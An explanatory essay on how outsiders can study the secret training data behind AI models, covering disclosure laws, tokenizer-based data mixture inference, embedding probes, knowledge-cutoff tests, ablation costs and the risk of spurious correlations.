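The investigations that found the cause of a behaviour mostly relied on unusual access to training data. OpenAI could search its own reward data for goblins, and Goodfire could alter and repeat a stage of OLMo 2's training because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its data. Outsiders have neither the data nor the money to repeat the training of the assistants most people use. Even with both, an investigator can mistake a coincidence in the counts for a cause.

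### Secret corpora

The developers of the strongest models don't publish their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. New questions and new companies may account for part of the fall, but most companies scored in both years also lost points. Training data was among the topics the 13 companies disclosed least about. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their models' weights, but averaged only 30.

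Researchers usually get round this by studying a fully open model. Current ones include Olmo 3, Apertus 1.5, Instella-MoE and Marin's 535-billion-parameter model. Feuer put Marin's assistant nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size, and the leading closed models are ahead of those. The lag matters little for a habit that weak and strong models share. If an open model also favours the number seven, an investigator can look for the cause in its training data and then argue that similar text had the same effect in other models. But investigators can't trace the origin of an ability, such as producing new mathematics, in a model that lacks it.

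Companies keep their training data secret partly because a rival who knew which data they chose could collect the same data without paying for the experiments behind the choice. They also have copyright suits to worry about. Anthropic settled one over books for $1.5 billion, and Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors accuse the companies behind xAI's Grok of pirating books. The law is still unsettled. A judge ruled that Meta's training on 13 authors' books was fair use, but the authors asked to appeal, citing conflicting decisions, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Publishing a corpus would let any potential plaintiff search it for evidence. It would also republish personal data, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

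Open datasets can disappear for the same reasons. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, was part of the Pile until its main public host removed it in 2023, after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Pythia and GPT-J had already trained on it. Anyone who now counts phrases in a copy of the Pile without Books3 will undercount how often they appeared in those models' training data, especially phrases from novels. Researchers can publish a list of every document in a corpus, with a hash of each, so that others can at least tell what is missing from their copy.

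### What the disclosure laws reveal

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training content when they release a new general-purpose model. For older models, they have until August 2027. The EU could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

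At first, few developers complied. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report finding no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI in January 2026. Of the five documents they could assess, the one for Apertus scored highest. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* described summaries from Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI as very hard to find. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

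The summaries contain little that a researcher could count. According to Maynard, in *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, developers place each kind of data in one of only three size bands, give the date they stopped collecting it, and answer yes-or-no questions about types of source. Developers who scrape the web also list the domains that supplied the most content, but they can say less about licensed data.

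California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, deals with similar issues. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists 12 topics that developers must address, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes personal information. But developers don't have to provide a searchable list of works. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how lawmakers weakened the bill from requiring "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets. OpenAI's summary names a few broad sources, such as public data and data from partners. Google has one brief statement for all its generative AI services, and Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three.

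xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that it forces the company to speak and to give up trade secrets. A judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November. AI researchers who support the law told the court that secret training data can hide benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They are right about the danger, but a high-level summary won't reveal contamination either, because checking for it requires the text.

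Shen and colleagues distinguish several levels of disclosure. The table applies them to the questions that researchers ask about training data.

| What the developer provides | What an outsider could test | What the outsider still couldn't test |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of sources, sizes and dates | Whether a benchmark is newer than the data | How often any phrase occurs |
| Yes-or-no answers about whether a document is in the corpus | Whether a particular page or test question leaked | Whether the page appears once or 10,000 times |
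| A random sample | The share of common kinds of text | Rare phrases and most individual facts |
| The full corpus, in training order | All the counts, and what retraining would change | Nothing, given enough money |

Both laws provide only the first level. Shen and colleagues add that outsiders can hardly verify even a summary by querying the model, because a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it.

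A company could also let researchers request phrase counts without showing them the corpus. This would be enough for most of the predictive studies described so far. But someone could copy out whole documents by starting with a rare phrase, finding which word follows it, adding that word and repeating. To prevent this, the company would have to limit the number of queries or withhold very low counts.

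### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders can learn something about a secret corpus from the token list, which many companies publish so that customers can estimate costs. The software builds the list by repeatedly merging the most common pair of adjacent tokens in a sample of text, so the order of the merges shows which pair was most common at each step. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses that order to work out what was in the sample.

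Suppose the sample contains only English and program code, and we know from public text how often three pairs occur in each. These figures are invented.

| Pair | Per 1,000 pairs of English | Per 1,000 pairs of code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 5 |
| ";" and a new line | 0 | 20 |
| ")" and ":" | 0 | 12 |

Let α be the share of code. If the software merged the semicolon pair first, that pair must have been at least as common as "th":

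20α ≥ 30(1 − α) + 5α, so α ≥ 0.67

If it merged "th" next, "th" must have been at least as common as the bracket pair:

30(1 − α) + 5α ≥ 12α, so α ≤ 0.81

Two merges already place the share of code between 67% and 81%, and a real list has tens of thousands. With many categories of text, the condition for each merge m and every other pair p is

Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σᵢ αᵢ cᵢ(p)

Here αᵢ is the share of category i, and cᵢ is how often a pair occurs in text of that category after all the earlier merges. The public text never matches the secret sample exactly, so no set of shares will satisfy every condition. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares that minimise the total violation.

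They tested the method on token lists they built from known mixtures. With five languages, the estimates were typically off by about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 points for random guesses. With five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, the typical error was 1.3 points, because different kinds of English share most of their vocabulary. The estimates also get worse when the public text differs in kind from the text used to build the list. For ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points when the researchers used Wikipedia to analyse lists built from web pages.

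"Data Mixture Inference" uses a tokenizer's merge list to estimate the mix of data the tokenizer was trained on. It estimates that this data was 99% English for GPT-2, 63% code for GPT-3.5, and 58% code for the first two generations of Claude. The estimated share of non-English text was 3% for GPT-3.5 and 39% for GPT-4o. The method can't be applied to Claude 3 because Anthropic didn't publish its merge list.

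These estimates are quite reliable for languages and code, but they describe the sample behind the token list, which can differ from the training corpus. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for its first Llama model, while the estimate from the token list is 23%. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta built the list from different text. The estimate of 63% code for GPT-3.5 may likewise not hold for its training data.

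Outsiders can learn more about a model's training data when the company publishes its weights. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, released in 2025, shares its token list with GPT-5. One investigator measured the length (L2 norm) of each token's row in gpt-oss's input embedding table. About 936 tokens had very short rows, probably because they never occurred in training. Among tokens with non-ASCII characters, those with the longest rows included Chinese phrases from adult and gambling websites.

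The investigator then asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 to translate some of these phrases. Each phrase is a single token, so a model can't work out its meaning from the characters and can translate it only if the token appeared in its training data. The two models translated only some of the phrases correctly, while Claude, the control, translated them all.

The phrases were certainly in the sample used to build the token list, and the models were very likely trained on the ones they could translate. This is unusually good evidence about individual strings. Most attempts to tell whether a given text was in a model's pretraining data do little better than chance, according to a survey that Hayase and colleagues cite. But the result doesn't show that OpenAI trained on adult websites, because the same phrases appear in lists of terms for moderators to block. Phrases with more search results on GitHub,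 a site for sharing code, were more likely to be translated correctly (a rank correlation of 0.45). This is only weak evidence that the text came from GitHub, since such phrases may be more common everywhere. The row lengths alone are also weak evidence, because they depend on training settings as well as token frequency.

Questions about dated events can show when a developer stopped collecting data. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, gave models eight-option multiple-choice questions about what happened on particular days. A model's error rate rises for events near the end of its training data, and Shankar took the midpoint of the rise as the cut-off. The estimate for GPT-5.4 agreed with OpenAI's published date. Anthropic gives a cut-off of May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, but the model seemed to do no better on the questions than earlier models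 with a January cut-off.

The midpoint is a reasonable estimate of when a model's detailed knowledge ends, though it can be too early because the web contains less text about recent events. Shankar also infers that every Anthropic model from Opus 4.7 onwards comes from the same pretraining run, since they share a cut-off around late December 2025. This inference is much less certain, because separate runs on data collected up to the same date would also produce models with the same cut-off.

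Each of these methods can recover a broad feature of the corpus or a few unusual strings, but not ordinary phrase counts. An outsider therefore still can't check how often "seven" follows "pick a number" in GPT-5's training data.

### Text that other models wrote

Even a complete corpus may not show where a model's habit began, because other models may have written some of the text. Suppose people choose seven in 30% of the number-picking passages on the web, and a commercial assistant chooses it 90% of the time. If the assistant wrote half of such passages in a new corpus and people wrote the rest, seven is chosen in 60% of them. That figure can still predict what a model trained on the corpus will do, and removing the assistant's passages before training would test whether they matter. But explaining the 60% requires explaining the assistant's 90%, and the assistant's training data are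 secret. Fully open models have this problem too, since a commercial model rewrote some of the Reddit threads in Olmo 3's training data as exam questions.

Developers can record which model wrote each synthetic document and what instructions it was given, so that investigators can count phrases with and without the synthetic text. The EU summary is more useful than usual here, because it has fields for the models that generated synthetic data. Developers could also use only fully open models to write the text, so that others could trace a model's habit back through several corpora.

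These records don't cover the synthetic text that developers collect by accident. A web crawl from 2026 includes many unlabelled pages written by chatbots. Comparing it with a crawl from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 can show whether a phrase became more common, but not whether chatbots caused the increase, because people's own writing also changed over those years. The answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning aren't in any corpus, so nobody can examine them later unless the developer saves them and their rewards.

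### The price of an experiment

The decisive test of a causal claim is an ablation, in which the researcher removes or changes the suspected text and trains the model again. The computing cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters that the model uses for each token, N, multiplied by the number of training tokens, D. Ettinger and colleagues priced one full run of the largest Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters and about six trillion tokens, at $2.75 million. Scaling from that gives

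cost ≈ $2.75 million × (N × D) / (32 billion × 6 trillion)

Chance differences between runs can hide a small effect, so the table also shows the cost of five repeats, the number Nadkarni and colleagues used. The last row is a guess for a leading commercial model, since companies don't publish these figures.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
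| Small model, short run | 1 billion | 20 billion | $290 | $1,400 |
| Small model, full corpus | 1 billion | 6 trillion | $86,000 | $430,000 |
| Largest Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | $2.75 million | $14 million |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | $5.9 million | $30 million |
| Assumed frontier model | 200 billion | 40 trillion | $115 million | $570 million |

These estimates could easily be off by a factor of two or more, because hardware prices and efficiency vary and the Olmo price includes some post-training. But the ratio between the first and last rows is about 400,000. A university group can therefore run hundreds of ablations on a small model, while even a large company would hesitate to run one ablation on its best model.

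Restarting training from a checkpoint, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, is less conclusive but much cheaper. Repeating 1% of the assumed frontier run would cost about $1.2 million.

Results from small models carry over to larger ones for some behaviours but not others. Models of very different sizes learn word statistics in a similar order. But only the two larger OLMo 2 models learned to compare countries' areas, so an ablation on a smaller model would have tested a different strategy from the one the larger models use. Post-training can also reverse an effect of pretraining data, as Tice and colleagues found when they added documents about badly behaved AI.

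A sensible compromise is to run the same ablation at three or four model sizes, each with the same post-training, and use the trend to predict the effect at the next size up. If the prediction holds, the researcher has some reason to extrapolate further. If the effect shrinks or changes direction as models grow, the small-model result is weak evidence about frontier models. This method doesn't work for abilities that only the largest models have.

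### Patterns found after the fact

Fast search tools make it easier to find false explanations as well as true ones. Suppose an assistant recommends some of 20 cities to tourists far more often than others. To find out why, an investigator counts how often each of 10,000 common words follows each city's name. Infini-gram could do all 200,000 counts in little more than an hour.

With 20 cities, an unrelated statistic has about a 0.5% chance of a correlation of 0.6 or stronger with the recommendations, in one direction or the other. Among 10,000 unrelated statistics, the expected number of such matches is

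10,000 × 0.005 = 50

Some of the 50 will probably suggest a plausible explanation. If "bridge" follows the names of the recommended cities especially often, the investigator may conclude that the model tends to recommend cities on rivers. The real number of matches could be much higher, because famous cities have high counts for almost every word.

Investigators can avoid this problem by settling the explanation before they look at the behaviour it should predict. They can use the first 20 cities to find a rule. Before testing it on 20 other cities, they can write down the corpus, the search phrases, the formula, the predicted rates and the result that would count as failure. There is about a three in four chance that none of the 50 chance matches would reach 0.6 again on the new cities.

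A rule can pass this test and still be wrong about the cause. If fame drives the recommendations, any count that correlates with fame will also predict them for new cities. The investigator should therefore check whether the rule predicts better than simpler ones, such as ranking cities by number of tourists, and whether counts from the model's training corpus predict better than counts from a corpus it wasn't trained on. The second difference will often be small, because Kandpal and colleagues found very similar counts across five corpora.

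A harder test is to apply the rule to a different behaviour. If counts explain why a model picks seven, the same formula should predict which colour and letter it picks and how often it calls heads in a coin toss. When the investigator tries the rule on a second open model, the most useful cases are those where the two models' corpora differ. If blue is more common in one corpus and green in the other, the counts might predict both models' answers, which general knowledge about people can't do.

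Few studies of training data have done this. Bhalla and colleagues came close when they predicted the effects of preference data before training on it. Such predictions are also possible for closed models. An investigator can choose a rule using open models, take the counts from a public web crawl, and publish forecasts for the next commercial model before its release. A failed forecast would be hard to interpret, because the model's secret corpus may differ from the crawl, but repeated successes would show that the rule works beyond the models used to find it.
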